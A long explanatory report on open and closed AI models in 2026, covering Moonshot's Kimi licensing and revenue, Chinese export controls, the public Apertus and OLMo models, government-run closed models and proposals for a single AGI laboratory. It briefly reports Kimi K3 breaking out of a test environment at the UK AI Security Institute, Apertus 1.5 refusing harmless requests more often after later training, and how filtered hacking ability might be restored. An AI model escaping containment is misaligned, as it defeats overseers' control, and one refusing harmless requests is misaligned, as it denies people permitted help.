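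DoorDash could move its work from K2.6 to K3 on its own computers without an agreement. It earns far more than $20 million a year, but it delivers food and doesn't sell access to models. If it used K3 only for internal work, it wouldn't have to display the name either. If K3 answered customers in the DoorDash app, the company would have to show the name but would still owe nothing. Cursor is a harder case because users of a coding tool control much of what goes into the model. The exception for finished products probably covers it, as long as Cursor doesn't also sell the model through an API.

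Moonshot can enforce this clause more easily than Meta could enforce Llama's bans on military use, because a host has to advertise what it sells. But the contracts create a new risk. An American host could previously download Kimi without dealing with Moonshot, and it is unclear whether US courts would let the government forbid that. A signed agreement is plainly a business transaction, and Webster and Xu argue that the Commerce Department could block it under its rules on foreign technology suppliers, or that the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Such action is a real possibility because US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling K3 from American models, as The Indian Express reported in July. Moonshot denies the accusation.

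### Revenue

Moonshot's published figures are for annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year. When sales are growing quickly, this figure is well above what the company has received in the past twelve months.

| When (2026) | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| Early March | Over $100 million |
| May | Over $200 million |
| June | $300 million |
| October | $1 billion |
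| December (expected) | $2 billion |

The March figure comes from CnTechPost and the May one from Fortune, which cites the company's financial adviser. The other figures come from people familiar with the company, in a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times published as *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Moonshot has filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong, so outsiders can't yet check any of these figures against its accounts. At $1 billion a year, it would take in about $250 million a quarter, compared with the $16.96 billion Anthropic made in the third quarter.

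More than 70% of the revenue came from the API by the summer, according to the Chinese-language article *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李, 2026). Some of those sales go through Amazon's cloud, where Moonshot has two arrangements. In one, Amazon lists Kimi in its marketplace, but Moonshot runs the model on its own computers. In the other, Amazon runs the model, which relieves Moonshot's chip shortage but gives Amazon more control over the customer.

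Revenue more than tripled between June and October, so opening K3 didn't stop Moonshot from selling it. K3 was also much better than its predecessors and might have sold well even with closed weights. The new licence probably explains little of the growth, because the talks with the largest cloud companies had barely begun by late August. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean that Moonshot makes a profit. According to Herald Business, Chinese companies charge so little to run their models that gaining users can increase their losses.

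### Leaving hacking out of the training data

In October 2026 Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a model about the same size as K3, and it published the weights on 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had noticed material on hacking and research into software flaws in the training text and the practice tasks. It removed this material from both and kept general coding.

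Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions, testing how well each could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, so K3.1 Pro failed twice as often. It is still good at hacking compared with its predecessor, which scored 33% according to The Next Web, so filtering removed only a small part of the improvement between the two models.

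As with Meta's Muse Spark, an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge to undo the filtering, but much of the knowledge needed for hacking is on the public internet. Moonshot's comparison measures the model as released, not how quickly a skilled team could restore the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning.

Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. This standard is relative, like the one OpenAI's staff worried about after their gpt-oss study. As closed models improve, it would allow Moonshot to publish weights with greater hacking ability.

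Government pressure may have influenced the decision. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect the precautions at Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba to a series of warnings from Beijing, including a proposed ban on exporting AI tools for cyberattacks. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only about a week after that proposal, too soon to have retrained such a large model in response. But officials had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year, so Moonshot could have anticipated the rules. It also had its own reason for caution, because K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

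### Three other Chinese choices

| Company | Release | What a large host owes | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open weights, permissive licence | Nothing | Its own low-priced API |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash, open weights under the MIT licence | Nothing | Local installations in 2025, its own API in 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, open weights under its own licence | Whatever it negotiates | Its own API |
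| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, closed | Not applicable, as it can't get the weights | Online shopping and cloud computing |

DeepSeek lets cloud companies sell its models without sharing the proceeds. 李 describes this as trading short-term income for worldwide influence and considers it an inefficient way to make money.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, earned 74% of its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan (roughly $100 million) by installing models on customers' own computers. It also worked on a national AI platform for Malaysia. Customers with local installations pay for installation and support, so it matters little to Z.ai that the model itself is free. In the first half of 2026, however, its API and developer platform brought in 825 million yuan, or 86.5% of its revenue.

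TMTPost explains the different licences by how each company makes money. It says Z.ai sells through its own API and can let others host its models, while Moonshot depends on outside hosts and has to charge them. This doesn't fit the revenue figures, since Moonshot also makes most of its money from its own API. Model size may matter more. K3 is so large that nearly everyone who wants it needs a host, so a charge on hosts covers most of the market. GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much as the standard GLM-5.3 in China and serves partly to bring developers to Z.ai's platform.

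MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also sets a $20 million threshold, but counts only revenue from the product that uses its M3 model. Below the threshold, commercial users must display the model's name and notify MiniMax.

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November without weights, although its Qwen family is among the most downloaded in the world. Alibaba leads China's cloud market, and keeping the best Qwen exclusive gives customers a reason to come to it. Amazon gave Ergo away to sell computing, but a foreign business that downloads Qwen will probably run it on an American company's cloud, and Alibaba would gain nothing from that. Ding and Anderson treat the decision as part of the wider caution about hacking, and that may have contributed, but Alibaba had tried keeping its most advanced Qwen on its own cloud before Beijing proposed the export rules.

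### What Beijing has said and done

Chinese officials have praised open models and considered restricting them within the same few months. On 8 July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that the world must "encourage open source and openness". An industry ministry official then said Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

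Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi followed this line with a point about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Some other observers took the line as a firm commitment.

The most concrete step came on 16 October, when two ministries proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft sets three thresholds for the core technology of large models, including weights: at least 10²⁶ operations of computing, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's leading models. Meeting any one is enough, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. K3 meets the weight threshold. Exporters of such a model would need a licence, and the draft would ban some exports outright, such as models that provide services after training on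 what the state classes as "core data".

The draft does not cover technology that is already public, including the K3 weights. Open-source releases would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs without an export licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This exception gives companies a new reason to keep their weights closed. Moonshot could sell API access to a future flagship abroad without a licence, but would have to apply for one before publishing the weights.

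A temporary requirement to register exports, including licences that let foreigners use model weights, took effect the same day. According to a state-media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open release within a week. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after that, so the new system has not stopped the release of even very large open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply but has chosen not to for now. Regulators have also opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot.

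China's main rules were still a proposal on 3 December, and the government had not published all the details of the simpler procedures. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, may not appear until around mid-2027 because new American rules restrict the foreign data centres where the company rents computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the Chinese rules take effect before then, Moonshot will probably need a licence from the Chinese government to publish K4's weights.

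## Apertus and OLMo: open models from a state and a nonprofit

Moonshot charges large hosts because it has to earn back the cost of training Kimi. Public and nonprofit developers are under less pressure to recover their costs, and some give away the training data and code as well as the weights. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus do this, and so does the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the American nonprofit that makes OLMo. Both models are well behind the best open models from companies.

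Researchers had already built one large open model with public money. In July 2022, BigScience, a one-year workshop with more than 1,000 volunteers, released BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights and was trained on text in 46 human languages. Tan and colleagues note that France's national research centre supported the project. But the workshop had no permanent staff or budget, and when it ended nobody had the job of training a successor. The Swiss project is meant to last longer, with regular new versions planned over several years.

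### Apertus and its data

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team also published the training code, copies of the model saved during training, and scripts for rebuilding the training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest fully open language model so far. BLOOM had more than twice as many weights, but its licence restricted some uses and it was trained on far less text.

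Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Developers who respect the file usually check it only when they collect a page. So if a newspaper blocks AI crawlers in 2024, the pages developers collected from it in 2018 stay in their datasets.

The Apertus team applied these opt-outs retroactively. It looked up the January 2025 version of the file for each of the million English-language sites and the million sites in other languages that supplied the most text. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted that site's pages from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. The team did not check smaller sites, and it kept the text of any site whose file it could not retrieve. The method also misses articles that someone has copied to a site without a block.

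About 40% of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English, and the data covers 1,811 languages. Apertus cannot necessarily hold a conversation in all of them. The later training that teaches the model to respond to users covered 149.

The team used the goldfish objective to stop Apertus from reciting its training text. Ordinary training corrects the model's prediction of every token, but the goldfish objective skips some, choosing whether to skip each token based on the 50 tokens before it. It therefore skips the same tokens each time a passage repeats, so the model never learns the whole passage.

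The team tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. On average, Apertus reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. It reproduced most of the text in only 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These works appear online in many slightly different layouts, and a single extra line break changes which tokens training skips, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

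### What Apertus cost and who uses it

The Swiss Confederation funds and supports Apertus, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025), and CSCS granted the computing time. Training the larger model took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The electricity cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Ai2 uses to estimate its own costs, the computing would cost about $12 million, excluding salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments.

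Some early users called Apertus "unusable". Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, which is less than one Llama model's downloads in a single month. Oleg Lavrovsky, the community lead for Apertus, knew of at least 70 outside deployments. He says the team always meant it to be a foundation that others adapt, not a rival to ChatGPT.

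The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including those of its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. The work suits the model well because it requires several languages and strict confidentiality. AI Singapore used Apertus for a Southeast Asian language project, partly because its researchers wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model. The Zurich agency Liip tried it in a tool that answers residents' questions, but had not used it for clients by September because its answers differed too much from the sources.

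In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5. It can process images and audio, work through a problem before answering, and handle four times as much text at once. Users now have to accept a usage policy and share their email address and username before downloading it. Anyone can still do this, so the model remains open in the sense used here.

The email addresses let the team tell users about updates. If someone asks the team to delete personal information, the team can filter it out of later versions but cannot change the copies people already have. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model, therefore advises users to download new weights every six months.

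### OLMo and its funders

Ai2 has released three generations of OLMo. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first, which came with the full training text, the code and more than 500 checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at regular points during training. Ai2 also provided tools for checking which text the model had processed at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second, which added models with up to 32 billion weights and their training logs. Researchers use the checkpoints to study when a model picks up each ability, as in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026).

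For the third generation, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the researchers published the data and checkpoints for every stage, including the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from which they drew their main training mix. Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips. They put the cost at $2.75 million, again counting only the computing for the final run.

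Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in 2014, and his fortune paid for most of its early work. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, announced $75 million for Ai2 to build open models for science, and Nvidia announced $77 million. Ai2, which develops OLMo, is therefore a private charity that also depends on public and corporate money. Nvidia's contribution fits its reasons for publishing Nemotron. The combined $152 million is about 0.6% of the $26 billion that Nvidia planned to spend on its own open models over five years.

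By late 2026 Ai2 no longer had a clear lead among fully open models. In October, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them in the mode where they reason before answering. K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-weight model from a project called LLM360, beat Ai2's strongest model, OLMo 3.1, on six of eight tests. OLMo 3.1 was from late 2025 and had fewer than half as many weights. To regain the lead, Ai2 would probably have to train a much larger model, which would use more of the grant than OLMo 3's $2.75 million.

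### How far they trail

Xu and colleagues also compared Apertus and OLMo with open-weight models of similar or smaller size from Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma). The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the reasoning mode.

| Test | Apertus 1.0, 70 billion weights | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
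| Hard general knowledge | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Writing short programs | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved a lot in ten months and almost caught up at following instructions. But Qwen and Gemma, which have fewer than half as many weights, beat it even on questions about Switzerland. The smaller Apertus does better against models of similar size. It beat a slightly larger Qwen at following instructions and scored within a few points of it on multilingual and cultural tests.

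These scores need some caution because different teams can get very different results from the same model. On IFBench, another instruction-following test, OLMo 3.1's reasoning version scored 68% in Ai2's own tests and 23% in the Apertus team's.

The best open models are much larger than any in the table. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus, and nobody seems to have compared the two directly. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Epoch AI has estimated that open models as a whole are about four months behind closed ones. If both estimates are roughly right, Apertus started well over a year behind the best open models. It has since narrowed the gap with its earlier rivals, but they have also improved.

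### Why they trail

Computing power explains part of the gap. Training the larger Apertus took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in China's proposed export controls. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that OLMo 3 was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3, a model of similar size whose performance it nearly matched.

A shortage of computing time also limits the experiments a team can do before the main run. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think they may have set the larger model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, too low. They had no time in their tight schedule to work out the right value at that scale, and they could do the full run only once. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that this allocation is open to debate.

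Using only openly available data probably lowers performance too. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that being truly open source means giving up some data, which affects performance. The opt-outs removed less than a tenth of the English text, so they probably matter less than the lack of the licensed and undisclosed text that companies can buy or collect.

Universities also find it hard to keep a team together. The first Apertus report lists 17 people in the core team, and only six are in the core team of version 1.5, though two others still contributed. Apertus is partly a way to train students, who are supposed to move on, while a company such as Moonshot can keep the people who learned from the last model.

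The later stages of training made the biggest difference in mathematics. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on worked examples, then let it attempt problems and reward correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the first Apertus scored 0.3% and OLMo 2 scored 4.6%. OLMo 3.1, which Ai2 had trained to reason at length, scored 80.6%. Apertus 1.5 added these later stages and scored 27.9%.

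This part of the gap seems to depend more on know-how than on chips. OLMo 3's later stages took only about nine of its 56 days, but its developers needed carefully chosen problems, reliable ways to check answers and repeated attempts to find the right settings. Ai2 publishes all of this, so other public teams can copy it. Valentina Pyatkin, who worked on OLMo 3, is on the core team of Apertus 1.5. The later stages can also cause problems, as when they made Apertus 1.5 much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

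Companies that serve millions of users can also learn from what they ask and where the answers fail. The developer of a model that runs on other people's machines sees little of this. Tan and colleagues make this point about all open models, as part of their argument that public bodies should do more than train models.

### Who should pay for running the models

The Apertus team's instructions describe running the larger model across four chips, so most people would need someone else to run it for them. Tan and colleagues conclude that open release alone will not give most people access to AI. They observe that public grants sometimes cover training but rarely inference. Users then depend on a few hosts that can raise prices or withdraw, and on companies such as Meta that can stop releasing models.

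They want public money to pay for running models, the later stages of training and collecting user feedback. Universities, national laboratories, public utilities or nonprofits would operate the service, and private companies would continue alongside them.

A training grant is not enough to keep a public assistant running. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country offers a free assistant to 2 million people who each receive 5,000 tokens of answers a day, and that running it costs $1 per million tokens. That is 10 billion tokens and $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. In a little over three years, the service would cost as much as the $12 million estimate for training the larger Apertus. With ten times the use, it would cost that much every four months. A government could easily afford this, but a university couldn't cover it with a one-off grant.

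Two small services already work roughly this way. CSCS (2026) announced that it would run Apertus 1.5 for its own users and, through them, Swiss academics. Everyone else can use the Public AI Inference Utility, whose maintainers include Joshua Tan, the paper's first-named author. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), people can chat with the smaller Apertus there without an account. These services show that public bodies and nonprofits can run an open model for outsiders. Figures on their costs and regular users would help show whether they could do so for a whole country.

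The main argument against the proposal is that commercial chatbots are cheap or free. Tan and colleagues reply that "access is not governance", since a company can change or withdraw a service without asking its users. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that a government can also cut off access. A better reason for a public service may be work that the market neglects, such as translating Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, or handling documents that may not leave a government office. Apertus has to be good enough and trustworthy for such work, but it doesn't have to outperform Gemma.

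Tan and colleagues take seriously the risk that public projects will be slow and that private interests will capture them. They point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes. These are weak comparisons for a product that rivals improve every few months, but better ones for the computing centres that would run it. They also concede that publicly funded inference would benefit companies such as Meta, because cheaper answers make the products built on them more valuable. Taxpayers would be paying part of those companies' costs.

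### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells closed models. He fears that widespread open models would lead to the kind of public provision that Tan and colleagues want. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's launch, Ball wrote on X that the model was roughly level with the best public models from the start of the year, but he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" (post reproduced in onusoz, 2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models.

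Ball seems to argue that developers cannot recover the cost of training a model if anyone can sell it, so private investors stop funding training and only the state is left to provide AI, as "digital public infrastructure". Ball calls this "full AI communism" and, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, "a dystopian hellscape".

Truth on the Market rejects both claims as misunderstandings of how markets create value. The first has some support so far. Mistral and Moonshot both began to require licences from hosts, which suggests that giving a model away with no conditions did not pay well enough. But those licences can also pay for open models without the state, and Nvidia and Amazon can cover the cost from chips and cloud computing. If closed developers lost their business to open models, the main providers might be chip and cloud companies instead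 of governments. That would not be communism, though it could also concentrate power.

A state that provides AI models also need not be the only provider. Tan and colleagues propose a public option alongside private companies, and the Swiss model is an example. Ball's warning would apply much more strongly if the government ran the only strong model and kept its weights private. The government would then decide what the model refuses and who may use it, and citizens would have no alternative. The Apertus team also makes such choices when it trains the model to follow a published charter of principles, but anyone who dislikes the charter can retrain the model or use another one.

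Ball's prediction can come true only if private money runs out, and there is little sign of that. Anthropic has made enormous computing commitments even as open models' share of use has grown. But closed models still lead, so investors have not yet had to decide whether to fund a frontier model when others give away equally good ones.

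## Government-run models that stay closed

There is no public evidence that any government has kept the world's strongest model to itself, which would be close to what Ball fears. Governments run closed models for secret work, but companies trained nearly all the ones known to outsiders. Most of the available information comes from press releases, officials' remarks and leaks, so the record is thinner here than for any other cell of the grid.

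### Unit 8200's Arabic model

The best-documented language model that a government body has trained for itself and kept closed belongs to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's cyber and surveillance unit. In March 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call reported that the unit was training a chatbot on intercepted Palestinian conversations.

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* draws on three unnamed security sources and a 2024 lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead. He said the army set up a team to adapt the technology after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it run the model on an offline system. Existing models also handled only formal Arabic, not the dialects people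 speak on the phone. When the Gaza war began in October 2023, the unit found the expertise it lacked among reservists from technology companies.

One source put the training text at 100 billion words of Arabic, some of it from surveillance. Even calls with no intelligence value, such as someone telling a friend they are waiting outside the school, helped teach the model how people talk.

The unit could hardly publish such a model. Models sometimes repeat their training text, which the Apertus team tried to prevent, so releasing the weights might expose private calls and reveal what the unit can intercept.

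Outsiders don't know how well the model works. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether anyone had put it to use. They don't give its size or say whether the unit trained it from scratch or built on someone else's published model. The army would not answer specific questions and said only that professionals oversee its use of such tools to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

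The Israeli state controls the model, which makes it public in the sense used here. But Palestinians in the West Bank, whose calls helped train it, cannot vote in Israeli national elections. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the data came from people nobody suspected of a crime, and that the tool could later help cast suspicion on them. Israeli voters, who can hold the army to account, learned of the project from leaks and a little-noticed lecture.

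+972 Magazine also reports that British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models and that the CIA has a chatbot for analysing publicly available information. It is unclear whether the CIA trained its own model or built the chatbot on someone else's. Foresight, the model trained on English patients' records, probably stays closed for a similar reason, since its training data is private too.

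### Company models on government machines

OpenAI later agreed to something close to what it had refused Unit 8200. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes a January 2025 agreement to put one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that researchers from all three American nuclear weapons laboratories share. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), o3 was running there on a classified network by August 2025, for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

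The public still can't get o3's weights, but the government's machine needs a copy of them to run the model. This weakens one of the main safety arguments for closed models, that the developer can watch how people use them. On a classified network, the developer presumably sees few or none of the requests and has to rely on its contract with the government instead.

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the magazine that Claude worked there like a chatbot on top of existing software and could not trigger a weapon. A model with that limit can still be involved in decisions about weapons. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that company models in classified systems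 were helping to analyse targets in Iran.

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries. An appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, according to The Next Web.

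In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to put their AI on its secret and top-secret networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying the Pentagon now had both open and proprietary suppliers. Michael told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September. He said relying on one model had been a mistake. Open weights reduce that dependence further, since no supplier can withdraw them.

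Military users still get less from AI than ordinary customers do. One official told Vincent that he or she could do in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription what took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's general chatbot platform had no API, and the official could not build agents on it.

The Pentagon has also discussed letting companies train versions of their models on classified data, which the models could previously process but not be trained on. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the training would happen in approved data centres and that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, but doesn't say who would own the altered weights. If the Pentagon did, it would have something close to a state-built model without paying for the initial, most expensive part of the training.

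There is little sign that the Pentagon is training a large model from scratch. In March 2026 its chief AI officer said that it was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models), but Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) describes an effort to replace Claude with another model, and the agreements that followed were with companies.

### What the Genesis Mission has built

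In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Officials also compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when President Trump launched it in November 2025 (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). The Department of Energy leads the mission, whose goal is instead to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

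After several delays, the department showed its platform in a recorded video in July 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway where researchers choose an existing model, get a key and start work, with access to laboratory data and simulation tools. One login works across the partner institutions, an arrangement the laboratories had found hard to set up. The department had funded 297 research projects by October.

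The mission's flagship model, Genesis-Science-1, will come from a company and have open weights, unlike a closed government model. Arcee AI (2026) will find the computing power, train the model and release it, while government scientists will supply data and tasks and judge the results.

Jamison (2026) reports in *The Genesis Mission* that the mission will include classified AI development by the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. That work could produce a closed model, and outsiders might not hear about it.

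The budget also suggests that Genesis is not trying to outbuild the companies. Twenty agencies have committed more than $5 billion (FedScoop, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, 2026). Anthropic alone owes about fourteen times that for computing over the next twelve months. Companies have promised the mission another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). Anthropic is one of them, even though the Pentagon, another partner in Genesis, calls the company a security risk.

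### One laboratory for the most dangerous models

Some researchers want a public laboratory to replace the companies at the frontier of AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international body that would be the only one in the world allowed to build advanced AI.

The plan would depend on limiting computing power. Member states would order cloud companies to block any training run above a set size, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out. The laboratory's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The laboratory's computers would not be connected to the internet. Members would share the benefits,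 beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, but the models would stay in the laboratory.

The main argument for closed, government-run models is that government control removes the commercial race. A laboratory with nothing to sell could pause for a year without losing customers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have investors and large computing bills. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, adds that the public would have democratic oversight of dangerous systems. Another argument is that companies may be unable to protect very powerful models from theft, a possibility that *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises in discussing a single American project.

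Other proposals take their names from earlier public projects. A "CERN for AI" would copy the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states run jointly. The name is a little misleading for a laboratory that keeps its models secret, because CERN publishes its findings. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, the international organisation that governments set up to own a global satellite network, is a better model because people are likely to use such AI mainly for commerce.

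*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies that follow government rules and whose shares people around the world can buy. The table below comes from *Open global investment comparisons and critique*. Its ratings are judgements, based on Bostrom's opinions where he gave them and the paper's own elsewhere.

| Model | Who controls it | Concentration of power | Effect on international conflict | Time to set up |
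|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | High | Increases it | Years |
| CERN | All governments | High | Reduces it | Years |
| Intelsat | Participating governments | Medium | Reduces it | Years |
| Several companies, open to investors worldwide | Host government and company leaders | Very low | Reduces it | Months |
| Status quo | Company leaders | Medium | Baseline | None |

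A single country's project would probably replace a race between companies with a race between states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other countries would fear for their security and might cut corners on safety to catch up. Rendall and colleagues see the same danger, along with a greater risk of war. A treaty that included both the United States and China would avoid much of this, but Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside whether governments would agree to one.

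The computing limit is also out of date. Training the larger Apertus took more than six times the suggested limit, so a Swiss university project would have been illegal. A ban on new training runs would not affect its weights, or those of much stronger open models, because people have already downloaded them. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw that smaller runs would produce stronger models and planned to lower the limit over time, which would outlaw still more ordinary research.

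One laboratory would also hold a great deal of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with low confidence, that merging the West's projects would probably do more harm than good for this reason. A government might not need a law to shut out competitors. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that a single project could take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model.

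Secrecy makes that power harder to check. Scientists at MAGIC would work in separate groups under strict monitoring, could go to prison for disclosing protected information, and could not join a similar project after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a project with 130,000 employees can stay secret, but Soviet spies worked inside it. They accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. Outsiders would still find fewer faults without access to the models. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the flaw in Fable's safeguards because they could use the model.

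The closed systems that governments already run are the best available evidence on public accountability, and they are not encouraging. There was no public debate about Unit 8200's model until reporters wrote about it. After OpenAI turned the unit down, the unit built its own model, so no supplier could set conditions on its use. The Pentagon lost months of work because of Anthropic's refusal, and a government laboratory would prevent such losses. Some people will see this independence from suppliers as an advantage, since elected governments, not companies, should decide what an army may do, but that argument is convincing only if legislators and courts can find out what the army is doing. The members of an international laboratory would at least have reasons to distrust each other, and the laboratory could give each of them the right to send inspectors.

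### Unfinished models for the government

In an August 2026 essay on Meta's website, Zuckerberg proposes giving the US government early access to the strongest models without requiring a public laboratory. He asks leading developers to provide technical staff and checkpoints of models still in training, so that government teams can repair critical systems before the models are released.

He wants this to happen during training because a review at the end would delay the release. He argues that even a two-month lead is very valuable and that a one-month delay could let foreign developers get ahead. He therefore prefers close cooperation to a fixed timetable for every model.

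Tests of an early checkpoint may not show what the released model will be able to do. For Apertus and OLMo, the later stages of training made the biggest difference in mathematics. A checkpoint may also lack the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which would make a stolen copy more dangerous.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the essay's warning against concentrated power, because one government would hold early copies of models from every leading American developer. Zuckerberg answers that the public would get the finished models soon afterwards, but he allows that the government might have "some period of advantage" and sets no rules for what it may do in that time. A model that can find flaws in American power stations for engineers to repair can also find flaws in other countries' power stations.

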